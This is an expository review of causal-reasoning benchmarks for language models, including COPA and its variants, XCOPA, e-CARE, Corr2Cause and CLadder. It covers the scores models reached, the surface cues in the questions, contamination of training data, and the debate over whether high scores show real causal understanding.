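The lead over the best story-based system was 4.8 points, less than the 6 or so needed to rule out luck if the two systems' mistakes are unrelated. Luo and colleagues also tried ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, but it covered only 23 of the 500 test questions, and they guessed the rest. It was right on 18 of the 23, so its knowledge was fairly reliable but far too narrow.

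### BERT, RoBERTa and SuperGLUE

The next gains came from language models pretrained on large amounts of general text. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and collected the scores others had reported.

BERT suited the task because its original training included judging whether one sentence could plausibly follow another. Kavumba and colleagues gave it the premise with each alternative in turn, always putting the cause before the effect. A small added layer scored each pair, and the alternative with the higher score was the answer. They trained the system on COPA's 500 development questions because there was no training set. A system trained on COPA's own questions can learn the question writers' habits as well as causal knowledge, so Kavumba and colleagues built a version called Balanced COPA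 to remove some of these cues.

| Published | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | PMI over blog stories | 65.4% |
| 2016 | CausalNet | 70.2% |
| 2017 | Causal word pairs, with phrases treated as units | 71.4% |
| 2019 | BERT-large, fine-tuned, in four studies | 70.5% to 76.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned, two reported scores | 87.7% and 90.6% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, prompted | 98.1% |
| 2024 | Llama 2 70B, prompted | 97.6% |

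BERT scored modestly higher than methods that counted causal phrases, and in one study it scored no higher. Mtarji (2019), in *Commonsense reasoning using path analysis on semantic networks*, reports 78.6% for another model pre-trained on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned. RoBERTa, with almost the same design as BERT, scored more than ten points higher than BERT. Its developers had dropped BERT's training in predicting whether one sentence follows another, so that training can't have been essential.

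Also in 2019, COPA became one of ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests that many developers used to compare models. The best COPA score at that point was almost 85%, according to Roemmele and Gordon. By January 2021 Google's T5 held the record.

COPA scores for fine-tuned models from this period have a wide margin of error. In *Improving Commonsense Causal Reasoning by Adversarial Training and Data Augmentation*, Staliūnaitė, Gorinski and Iacobacci (2021) trained RoBERTa-large repeatedly on the same 400 questions, changing only the random seed. Even after they discarded the most extreme runs, test accuracy ranged from 82.8% to 88.8%, with an average of 86.2%, so one lucky run could have looked like an advance of several points. When they swapped words for synonyms in the training questions and added 76 altered questions that an earlier version of the model had answered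 wrongly, the average rose to 87.4% and the lowest score to 85.8%.

### When the test stopped separating strong models

In 2024, Roemmele and Gordon, who helped create COPA, tested eleven open models on its 500 test questions without fine-tuning the models. Each prompt contained four solved questions from the development set, followed by the question to answer.

| Model | Accuracy | | Model | Accuracy |
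|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B | 53.2% | | MPT-30B | 84.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 53.8% | | Llama 2 13B | 85.0% |
| BLOOM-176B | 57.6% | | Phi-2 | 90.2% |
| MPT-7B | 65.6% | | Mistral-7B | 93.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.6% | | Llama 2 70B | 97.6% |
| Falcon-40B | 84.4% | | | |

Larger models beat smaller ones from the same family, but size alone doesn't explain the scores. BLOOM-176B, the largest of the eleven at 176 billion parameters, did worse than the 2011 systems that counted words. Phi-2, the smallest at 2.7 billion, came third. Microsoft had chosen and generated training text for it that was rich in everyday knowledge.

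COPA therefore still separated weak models from strong ones in 2024, but it had stopped separating the strongest from one another by 2023, when GPT-4 scored 98.1%. Llama 2 70B got 12 of the 500 questions wrong (97.6%). Near 98%, two models have to differ by about 1.7 points before the gap is clearly more than luck, so a model that matched a person's 99% would not be clearly better than Llama 2 70B. Roemmele and Gordon wrote that the test would "soon become outdated", and that models might have seen the questions in training, since they are available online.

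The models were much worse at writing such questions than at answering them. Roemmele and Gordon had each model write up to 1,000 and checked a random 300 from each, counting a question as valid only if an expert and two paid raters all preferred the alternative the model had intended. Llama 2 70B did best, with 46% valid. When it answered its own questions, it chose the alternative it had marked as right only 86% of the time. The models that were best at answering COPA questions also tended to be best at writing new ones.

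*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) turns 105 of COPA's effect questions into a rating task. It pairs each premise with each of its two possible results separately, which gives 210 pairs. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each result from 0 to 100, and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each pair 30 times.

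People and models mostly agreed about results that people found very likely or very unlikely. For results in between, people's ratings varied widely, while the models seldom gave middling ratings and their repeated answers varied much less. The difference in variation is less telling than the lack of middling ratings, because 30 answers from one model aren't quite comparable to answers from 30 people. A new group of people gave average ratings very close to the original group's, even for the middling pairs, so the models' ratings of those pairs weren't just another reasonable opinion.

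### XCOPA and e-CARE

Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues published *XCOPA* in 2020 to test whether a model's common sense carries over from one language to another. Translators put COPA's questions into 11 languages, each from a different family: Estonian, Haitian Creole, Indonesian, Italian, Quechua, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese and Chinese. Annotators labelled the answers again. Because the questions are the same in every language, a model that does well in Chinese and badly in Swahili presumably has the causal knowledge but can't use it in Swahili.

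*SoT* (2025) proposes a way of prompting models to reason in several languages. With this method, a small 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.8% on XCOPA in Chinese and 67.4% in Italian, but between 50% and 52% in Estonian, Haitian Creole, Quechua, Swahili and Tamil, no better than guessing. Without the method, the model averaged 15% across all the languages. That is so far below chance for a two-choice test that the model was probably failing to give answers in a form the scoring program could read. XCOPA can still show large weaknesses in small models, but a low score may reflect poor command of the language or the answer format as much as poor causal knowledge.

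e-CARE's questions have the same two-choice form as COPA's, but each comes with a written explanation of why the right answer is right, and the model has to produce an explanation too. In an invented example, someone leaves ice cream on a table and it turns to liquid. A good explanation would be that ice cream melts at room temperature, a general fact that also covers other cases. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces e-CARE's material to GenericsKB, a collection of general statements of this kind.

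Researchers can score a model on e-CARE both for choosing the right alternative and for explaining its choice. The choice is easy to grade automatically, but explanations are harder because two good ones can share few words, so Gao and colleagues graded GPT-4's explanations by hand.

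## Surface cues and leaked answers in COPA

In 2019 Kavumba and colleagues searched COPA's alternatives for habits of wording that BERT and RoBERTa could have picked up from the development questions.

### Words that give the answer away

They borrowed their measures from Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, who had found that the word "not" predicted many of the correct answers in a test of argument reasoning.

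- A word's *applicability* is the number of questions in which it appears in one alternative but not the other.
- Its *productivity* is the share of those questions in which the alternative containing the word is the right one.
- Its *coverage* is its applicability as a share of all the questions.

A word with a productivity of 50% is no help. One well above 50% marks the right alternative, and one well below 50% marks the wrong one. These are the five words with the highest coverage in the development questions:

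| Word | Applicability | Coverage | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| the | 85 | 17.0% | 38.8% |
| to | 82 | 16.4% | 40.2% |
| was | 55 | 11.0% | 61.8% |
| in | 47 | 9.4% | 55.3% |

When only one alternative contains "a", that alternative is correct 61 times out of 106. For "the", it is correct 33 times out of 85. Some rarer words are stronger cues. The share of such cases in which the alternative containing the word is correct, called the word's productivity, is 75% for "mother", 73% for "went" and 25% for "woman".

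Each of these cues is weak on its own. Even if the five words in the table never occurred in the same question, a guesser who followed all of them would get only about 57% of the development questions right. Chance could also explain some of the imbalance. If "the" had no connection with the answer, a split as uneven as 52 to 33 would still occur about one time in twenty, and checking many words makes it more likely that at least one will show such a split by chance.

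A better check is whether the cues carry over to new questions. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the alternatives alone, without the premises, which should leave it guessing. It averaged 59.6% on the test questions over three runs, about four standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, so the alternatives do contain some clues to the answers. Kavumba and colleagues did not report the same test for BERT.

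### Mirrored questions

Kavumba and colleagues built Balanced COPA to cancel these cues. For each question in the development set, they added a second with the same two alternatives and a new premise that makes the other alternative correct.

| | Original question | Mirrored question |
|---|---|---|
| Premise (what was the cause?) | The woman hummed to herself. | The woman trembled. |
| She was in a good mood. | Right | Wrong |
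| She was nervous. | Wrong | Right |

Only the first alternative contains "a". That alternative is the right answer to the original question and the wrong answer to the mirrored one, so the word's productivity over the pair is exactly 50%. The same is true of every other word and of any other property of the alternatives, such as their length. A model that ignores the premise therefore gets one question in each pair right.

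Mirroring doesn't remove cues that depend on the premise and the alternative together. If the right alternative tends to be closer in topic to its premise, a model can still use that similarity to choose it.

Five fluent English speakers wrote the 500 new premises and were told to reuse as many words as possible from the original premise and few from the alternatives. Crowd workers then answered 100 original questions and 100 from the balanced set. Their majority vote was right on 100% of the original questions and 97% of the balanced ones, but agreement among individual workers fell from a kappa of 0.973 to 0.798. Some of the new premises take careful reading. For example, in one original question, "I received a package in the mail" leads to curiosity about the package. The mirrored premise is "I received someone's package in the mail", and the correct answer is taking it to the post office.

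### Easy and hard questions

Balanced COPA changes only the training questions. Kavumba and colleagues still tested on the original 500 test questions. They labeled 190 of these "easy" because the model that had seen only the alternatives got them right in all three runs, and they labeled the other 310 "hard".

The division is rough, since a model that guesses the same way three times will be right on some questions by luck. But it reflects more than how difficult the questions are. The 2011 program that counted words in blog stories, and never trained on COPA, scored 65.8% on the easy questions and 65.2% on the hard ones.

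| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

BERT scored 12 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones after training on the original set, and the gap disappeared after training on the full balanced set. It beat the best earlier system, which counted causal word pairs, by 8.6 points on easy questions but only 2.9 on hard ones, so most of its apparent advance came from cues. Without them, its overall score fell only from 76.5% to 74.5%, which is less than the variation between BERT's own runs. Kavumba and colleagues concluded that BERT exploits the cues when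 it can and learns the task to some degree when it can't.

They also measured each word's effect on the model's score for an alternative, as a share of the effect of all the words. For BERT, the share for "woman" fell from 8.0% to 4.8% after balanced training, and the shares for "mother" and "went" each fell by about one percentage point.

They concluded that RoBERTa did not appear to rely on cues, but elsewhere in the same paper they say that the gap between its scores on easy and hard questions suggests some reliance. The table fits the second statement better. The gap was 6.3 points after training on the original questions, 2.0 after training on the same number of balanced questions, and zero after training on all 1,000. Still, RoBERTa did well without the cues, scoring 85.3% on hard questions, which is more than any earlier system scored on easy ones.

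### Closeness to the premise

In 2021, two researchers in Shanghai argued that Balanced COPA had not addressed a bigger problem. They suspected that models choose whichever alternative is closest in topic to the premise. A program that only measured how similar two sentences are in meaning answered 66.8% of COPA questions correctly, compared with 69.5% for their fine-tuned BERT.

Kavumba and colleagues also found that BERT, with no training on COPA, scored 65.0% or 66.4%, depending on model size, by judging whether one sentence could follow another. Counting words in blog stories scores about the same. Some form of association seems to be enough to answer about two-thirds of COPA's questions, even though the wrong alternatives were written to prevent this.

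The Shanghai researchers ran two tests, averaging the results of each over up to 20 training runs. In the first, they added a copy of the premise as a third alternative. A person would dismiss it because nothing causes itself, but no sentence could be more similar to the premise. Choosing among three alternatives is harder than choosing between two, so they compared adding the copy with adding a random sentence from another question.

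In the second test, the researchers hid whether each question asked for a cause or a result by putting its two sentences in a random order. These models learn the question type only from that order, in which the cause normally comes first, so half of the questions then had the wrong type. The researchers expected a model that uses the question type to score its usual accuracy on the half with the right type and 50% on the rest. The last column of the table gives the expected overall accuracy.

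| Model | COPA | Random third alternative | Premise as third alternative | Question type hidden | Expected with type hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal word pairs | 70.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 61.1% | 60.4% |
| BERT | 69.5% | 59.3% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 59.8% |
| RoBERTa | 86.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 82.8% | 68.2% |
| ALBERT | 88.0% | 86.7% | 71.9% | 80.2% | 69.0% |
| DeBERTa | 91.6% | 90.8% | 77.9% | 87.8% | 70.8% |

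BERT chose the copied premise nearly every time. Its later relatives, ALBERT and DeBERTa, lost 13 to 17 points, and the old method of counting causal word pairs lost none.

The copied premise makes the test slightly unfair, because no real COPA question contains one and the models could not have learned to reject it. Failing the test shows that a model hasn't learned that events can't cause themselves, but not that it answers ordinary questions by similarity. A model that did only that could hardly reach 91.6%.

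The test with the hidden question type has a different weakness, because in most COPA questions the wrong alternative has no causal connection with the premise in either direction. The earlier question asked why a man fell unconscious and offered a blow to the head and a stolen wallet as choices. Someone asked by mistake for the *result* would probably still choose the blow, as the only event with an obvious connection. Ignoring the direction of a cause is a real fault, but a model can do that and still recognize causal connections.

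### Telling causes from effects

The two researchers then built BCOPA-CE, a test in which direction does matter. It pairs each of the 500 COPA test premises with one true cause and one true effect, and the model is asked once for the cause and once for the effect. For the premise "The accident was my fault", the effect is "I felt guilty" and the cause is "I was absent-minded". A model that ignores the question type gets exactly half of the questions right. People got 99% or more.

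They also proposed a change to training. The usual procedure minimises a loss $L_{\text{CE}}$ that is small when the model gives the right alternative a high score. They added a penalty:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(z_0^r - z_1^r)^2$$

Here $z_0^r$ and $z_1^r$ are the scores that the model gives the two alternatives when the question type is reversed, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. If the reversed scores are 3 and 1, the penalty is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, and if they are equal it is zero. The model therefore learns to score the alternatives equally when neither answers the question.

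The table compares this with ordinary training and with training on Balanced COPA. The hard questions are the 310 from Kavumba and colleagues.

| Model | BCOPA-CE, ordinary | BCOPA-CE, balanced | BCOPA-CE, penalty | Hard, ordinary | Hard, balanced | Hard, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.5% | 51.1% | 64.1% | 61.6% | 69.7% | 63.6% |
| RoBERTa | 73.0% | 69.2% | 83.9% | 83.1% | 87.0% | 84.5% |
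| ALBERT | 80.5% | 71.4% | 86.7% | 86.9% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| DeBERTa | 72.3% | 69.8% | 86.3% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 89.7% |

BERT could barely tell causes from effects when a question offered one of each. DeBERTa scored 72.3% on these questions, down from 91.6% on COPA itself. In one COPA question, the model must pick the reason a man's voice carried clearly through an auditorium. DeBERTa correctly chose that he "spoke into the microphone" rather than that he greeted the audience. When the greeting was replaced with "Everyone heard him", which is an effect, DeBERTa chose that instead.

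Training on Balanced COPA made every model worse at this. The researchers suggest that seeing each pair of alternatives twice made the models rely even more on similarity. That makes sense, since a mirrored question can only be solved by matching the alternative to the premise, and topic is the easiest thing to match.

The penalty raised scores by 6 to 14 points on BCOPA-CE and by 0.6 to 1.6 points on COPA itself, without any new questions. The models probably already had much of the knowledge about causal direction, but ordinary COPA training didn't require them to use it. The penalty isn't quite right in principle, because a reversed question sometimes has a sensible answer. For example, if the question asks for the cause of losing your balance on a ladder instead of the result, climbing the ladder is a better answer than falling off. This seems to have done little harm, because the penalty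 had such a small weight.

### COPA in the training data

Current models mostly answer COPA from a prompt, so they have less opportunity to learn patterns in how its questions were written. The greater concern is *contamination*, the presence of the test questions or answers in the training data. Roemmele and Gordon expected developers to have removed test questions, as is usual practice, but noted that outsiders can't assume they did.

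Researchers can check directly for leaked test questions only when they have access to the training text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a search of four open collections for the questions of 82 tests, which counted a question as present if all its parts occurred in one document. Most of the tests did not appear at all, but COPA's test set was present in full in RedPajama, a public imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama models. A single document containing the whole test would be enough to produce that result. The search did not check for the answers, so it gives an upper limit on exact copies.

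A model doesn't necessarily benefit from having test questions in its training data. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, tried to measure this benefit in four sizes of Llama 1 and three sizes of Pythia, an open model trained on the Pile text collection. They attached the right alternative to each COPA premise and searched the training text for matching runs of at least eight tokens. They then compared each model's score on the whole test with its score on the questions they had not flagged as contaminated. The difference is the *estimated performance gain* from contamination.

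One study flagged up to about half of COPA as possibly leaked but found no significant gain from the leakage for any of the seven models. On some other tests the largest Llama model gained 10 points or more, and on HumanEval, a programming test, it gained 18.

But COPA is a small test, so this method could miss a sizeable effect. If a model gets 80% right and 250 of the 500 questions are clean, the standard error on the clean half is 2.5 points, and the gain would need to be about 5 points to stand out from noise. Because the gain compares the clean half with the whole test, the model would have to score about 10 points higher on the leaked half than on the clean half. Singh and colleagues report that the COPA curves trended upwards, but their method could not distinguish this from chance.

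There is less evidence about leaks in models whose developers keep the training data private. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collects reports of leaked tests, and its entry for GPT-3 names SuperGLUE as a whole, which includes COPA.

### Scores on new questions

Another approach is to test a model on questions it can't have seen. Roemmele and Gordon had each of their eleven models answer 908 of the model-written questions that their raters had judged valid.

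| Model | Original COPA | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Phi-2 | 90.2% | 94.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.6% | 87.1% |
| MPT-7B | 65.6% | 76.4% |

The models that did best on the original questions also did best on the new ones, which Roemmele and Gordon take as evidence that the original scores aren't just a product of memorisation. They also found that when models copied existing COPA questions instead of writing new ones, they copied them only from the examples in their prompts, not from memory.

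The new questions were easier, since nearly every model scored higher on them, so the comparison can't rule out that memory added a few points to scores on the originals. But Llama 2 70B's score rose, and it should have fallen a long way if the model had relied mainly on memorised answers.

Chi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. They had GPT-3.5 write questions from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024, after the training data for the models they tested was collected. One set of questions is plain, and the other adds invented causes and effects to mislead the models.

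| Model | COPA | e-CARE | Questions written by ChatGPT | News, plain | News, with traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.2% |

Chi and colleagues argue that models do well on old tests by recalling causal knowledge from their training text, and do worse on new material because they have no such knowledge to recall. The drop in scores is large, but the new questions, which a language model wrote from whole news articles, differ from COPA in much more than their date. A question about a political story can be harder than one about a ladder, whether or not the model has read the story before.

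The scores also don't follow the age of the material, because the tests vary in difficulty. Three of the four models did better on the recent ChatGPT-written questions than on e-CARE, which draws on sentences published by 2020. Claude 3 Opus scored 13 points lower on e-CARE than on COPA, although Chi and colleagues think both were probably in its training data.

Chi and colleagues' second piece of evidence is a statistical test for whether a model was trained on a given text, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. The test relies on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a familiar text contains fewer. It averages the log probabilities of the least likely words, say the bottom 10%. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text.

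Chi and colleagues report negative log-likelihoods for Llama 3 of 16.6 on COPA and 9.0 on the plain news questions. They read the smaller number as a sign of fresher text, but a smaller negative log-likelihood means that the model gave the words a higher probability. By Shi and colleagues' rule, the news questions would therefore be more familiar to the model than COPA, the opposite of Chi and colleagues' conclusion.

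The method can't settle whether COPA leaked, so we can't infer from these scores that the models had trained on the news questions and not on COPA. Shi and colleagues found that short texts are harder to classify, and COPA's sentences are very short. The opening words of any short text are hard to predict because nothing comes before them, so COPA would get a high score whether or not the models had trained on it. Even on longer texts, when given one text that a model has seen and one that it hasn't, the method ranks them correctly only about 72% of the time on average.

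### Reordered, reworded and missing text

A model that had memorised "Alternative 2" as the answer to a COPA question would fail if someone swapped the alternatives, and one that had memorised the sentences might fail if someone rephrased them. Both tests would be easy to run, but no published study seems to have run them on a current model. No 2026 study seems to have examined leaked COPA questions either.

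Roemmele and Gordon cite work on other tests in which reordering or relabeling the answers changed accuracy drastically, though less for more capable models. The closest evidence for COPA itself is the change of format described earlier. GPT-4 almost always chose the right alternative, but when asked about each one separately, it answered "yes" to most of the wrong ones. A near-perfect score can therefore depend on the two-choice format, but this result doesn't show whether memorization contributed to the score.

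The same gap exists for answering without the premise. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave four open models the answer choices from three other tests without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. Llama 2 70B got 58.5% on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of everyday knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. HellaSwag is an extreme case, because people wrote its right answers and a program wrote the wrong ones, leaving differences in style. People wrote both alternatives in COPA, so it should be less exposed to this problem.

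Memorisation did not seem to explain those scores. Balepur and colleagues showed the models each question with its choices blank, or with the right answer printed four times, and asked for the letter of the correct choice. A model could work out the letter only if it had memorised the original layout, and the models almost never did noticeably better than the baseline. A model can also work backwards from the choices to the likely question. Among 43 science questions that Llama answered correctly this way with a guessed question that made sense, 42% of the guesses matched the original's meaning.

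All of these methods would transfer to COPA, and the mirrored questions from 2019 would make the premise test stricter. A current model could answer both questions of each pair and get credit only if both answers were right. A model that ignored the premises would then score close to zero, because it would tend to pick the same alternative both times, and that alternative can't be right for both questions. The mirrored questions have also been on the web since 2019, so a careful tester would have to write new premises.

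## Whether high scores show causal understanding

Llama 2 70B did as well on newly written COPA questions as on the originals, so memorised answers can't explain much of its score. This doesn't settle whether the model understands causes. Inferring understanding from a high score requires three premises.

1. *The gold labels track causation.* Annotators must have recorded what caused what, and not just what a writer claimed or what struck them as a good explanation.
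2. *Nothing else would produce the score.* A system without causal understanding has to do clearly worse on the same questions, so the score needs a rival to compare with, such as a program that sees only part of each question.
3. *The skill carries over.* The model also has to do well when the wording, subject and format change.

What it takes to meet them depends on the ability in question, because "understanding causes" can mean at least three things.

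- *Recalling a causal fact*, such as that a falling hammer can break a toe. COPA mostly tests this. Learning the fact from text is fair, since people learn many facts that way. Having seen the question itself is not.
- *Reading a causal claim*, as in Causal-TimeBank. The right label is what the writer asserted, so here knowing the fact is a shortcut.
- *Working out what an intervention would change*, given some assumptions. The right label follows by calculation, and both familiar facts and familiar phrasing are shortcuts.

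None of the three benchmarks requires a calculation of that last kind. In an invented example, half of the students at a school are diligent.

| Students | Share who drink coffee | Pass rate with coffee | Pass rate without coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Others | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Four in five coffee drinkers are diligent, so 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of them pass, compared with 50% of the students who don't drink it. Yet coffee lowers the pass rate by 10 points in both groups. If the school made everyone drink coffee, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% would pass, and if it banned coffee, 65% would. In Judea Pearl's notation, where "do" marks an intervention and $z$ is the kind of student, the calculation is

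$$P(\text{pass} \mid do(\text{coffee})) = \sum_z P(\text{pass} \mid \text{coffee}, z)\,P(z)$$

### The causal parrot argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models only repeat causal facts they have met in text. They start from a theorem about Pearl's three levels of question: which things occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. Observations can't settle the two higher levels without causal assumptions. For example, a register might show that 70% of coffee drinkers and 50% of others passed an exam, whether coffee helped, harmed or did nothing. So a model that learns only from patterns in data should fail at causal questions, however large it is.

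Language models still answer many causal questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues attribute this to training text that already contains other people's causal conclusions. For example, a model can learn from an encyclopedia that temperature falls with altitude without ever seeing a measurement. Their main example is that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates (a correlation of 0.791), presumably because wealth drives both. A model can learn from a text explaining this that handing out chocolate wouldn't produce more laureates, even though nobody has run that experiment.

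"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" conjectures that a model gives the right causal answer only when its training text contained the fact and repeating it reduced the training error. The paper acknowledges that this can't be proven without identifying where the facts in the training data came from. Its experiments test only whether models give the right answers when asked.

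The older models mostly didn't show causal understanding. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?", GPT-3 scored 45% and two other models scored 50% and 20%, while always answering "yes" would score 75%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but an early version of the questions was already online when OpenAI trained it.

Another of their results is some evidence against the conjecture, though it rests on only six questions. The questions described causal chains between things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and GPT-4 answered all six correctly. Presumably no training text describes what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 must have combined the statements in the prompt. It may have learned the pattern "X causes Y, Y causes Z, so X causes Z" from text too, but applying a general rule to unfamiliar terms is much of what people mean by reasoning.

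### What Kıcıman and colleagues found

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues took a more favourable view in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. They tested methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three kinds of task:

- Given the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, say which causes the other. Accuracy was 97%, 13 points above the best earlier method.
- Answer questions about what would have happened in a changed situation. Accuracy was 92%, a gain of 20 points.
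- Read a short story and decide whether an event was a necessary cause (the outcome needed it) or a sufficient one (it was enough). Accuracy was 86%.

Kıcıman and colleagues also checked for memorisation by giving models the first columns of a dataset and asking for the rest. According to *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), GPT-4 filled in 61% of the cells and 25% of whole rows correctly. The dataset was therefore probably in its training data, but that is not enough to explain its 97% score. If GPT-4 had memorised the answers to 61% of the pairs and guessed the rest at random, it would have scored about 80%. Kıcıman and colleagues add that the models did well on datasets created after their training ended.

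Using newly written questions addresses memorization of the benchmark but not the parrot argument, which is about memorization of the facts. A new question can still ask about a fact that has been in encyclopedias for a century.

Zečević and colleagues respond to the 97% result by arguing that the 108 cause-and-effect pairs are a poor test, because the people who collected them don't guarantee that every label is right. They cite a pair that links the week of measurement to the protein content of cows' milk, and call good scores on such data meaningless. The example seems badly chosen, because anyone who knows that milk can't change what week it is can get the direction right without knowing about cows.

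The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Kıcıman and colleagues say that the models work from the names of variables, ignore the measurements and fail in unpredictable ways. They recommend using the models to help experts set up a causal analysis. Both sides accept that models know many causal facts. They disagree over whether models can do anything more, and a test built from well-known facts can't settle that.

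*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) extends the memory test to published causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. If a model reproduces a graph exactly, it has most likely memorized it. The paper proposes new benchmarks drawn from recent science.

### Corr2Cause: from correlations to causes

In Corr2Cause, a model reads a list of correlations and must decide whether a causal claim follows from them. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced it with more than 200,000 computer-generated questions. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the statistics.

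If A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden variables, the only graph that fits has arrows from A and B to C, so "A causes C" is valid. If instead all three correlate, but A and C are independent given B, the possible graphs are a chain from A through B to C, the same chain reversed, and a graph in which B causes both A and C. "A causes C" is true only in the first, so it is invalid.

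Fine-tuned models looked excellent at first. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 94.7%, but it fell to 55.5% when the test questions were paraphrased, so it had mostly learned the phrasing. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, prompted reasoning models to follow a standard procedure instead:

1. Connect every pair of variables, then remove the connection between any two that are independent, or become so once other variables are known.
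2. Find variables that are common effects of two others, as C is in the first example.
3. Work out the direction of as many remaining arrows as possible, for instance by ruling out loops.
4. Check whether the claim holds in every graph that is left.

| Model | F1, all steps in one prompt | F1, one prompt per step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6% | 79.8% |
| o3-mini | 66.3% | 83.8% |

Random guessing scores 20.4%, and GPT-4 scored 29.1% in the original tests. The questions have been public since 2023, so the newer models may have trained on them, but a model recalling answers would gain little from having the steps split up. The prompt supplies the method, so the results are evidence that the models can carry out a causal inference procedure, but not that they would use it without being told to. These scores date from July 2025, and both models are far behind current ones.

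### CLadder: calculating the effect of an intervention

CLadder, also from 2023, covers all three of Pearl's levels. *CRAwDAD* (2025) counts 10,112 questions and illustrates the levels with coffee: whether coffee drinking goes with higher test scores, whether making students drink it would raise their scores, and whether Bob, who scored 85% after drinking it, would have done worse without it. A program picks a causal graph and some probabilities, writes a yes/no question around them and calculates the answer. Because it can keep producing new questions, it seemed to solve the problem of leaks. Replacing the everyday nouns with nonsense words lowered GPT-4's score by only about 5 points.

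In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and tested models up to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4 scored 71.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% when it reasoned before answering and 81.4% when it didn't, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% with reasoning and 84.4% without.

Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as question length, the first few probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". It scored 86.8%. Many questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Questions about collider bias (a misleading correlation that appears when looking only at cases with a shared effect) are easier still, because the answer to "does X affect Y" is always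 no and the answer to "does X not affect Y" is always yes.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-4 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those who received it | 99.0% | 74.3% | 88.6% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| What would have happened under fixed rules | 48.6% | 67.1% | 94.0% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 71.0% | 94.7% |

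In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of the causal graph and the background from the questions. Without these, a question shouldn't have a definite answer, but five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers deleted probabilities instead, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. They also found that removing "hard" from "hard-working" could take GPT-5.2 from always right to nearly always wrong on one question.

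Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data online. They make a strong case that the test has shortcuts and that models can learn them through exposure alone, since four open models that began between 52% and 64% all scored above 94% after training on 16,000 examples. The evidence that current models rely on these shortcuts is weaker.

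The clearest evidence against the view that GPT-5.5 uses the same shortcut as the random forest comes from questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, where GPT-5.5 gets 94% and the forest is at chance. GPT-5.5 also does worse than the forest on the effect of a treatment on those who received it, which would be odd if both used the same shortcut. The deletion results are also weaker evidence against causal understanding than they look. About a quarter of the questions ask only about association, which doesn't require the graph, and a sensible person without the graph would probably also guess from the two probabilities. The fragile answers apparently came from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, which scored 74.9% on that type of question, compared with 99.1% with reasoning.

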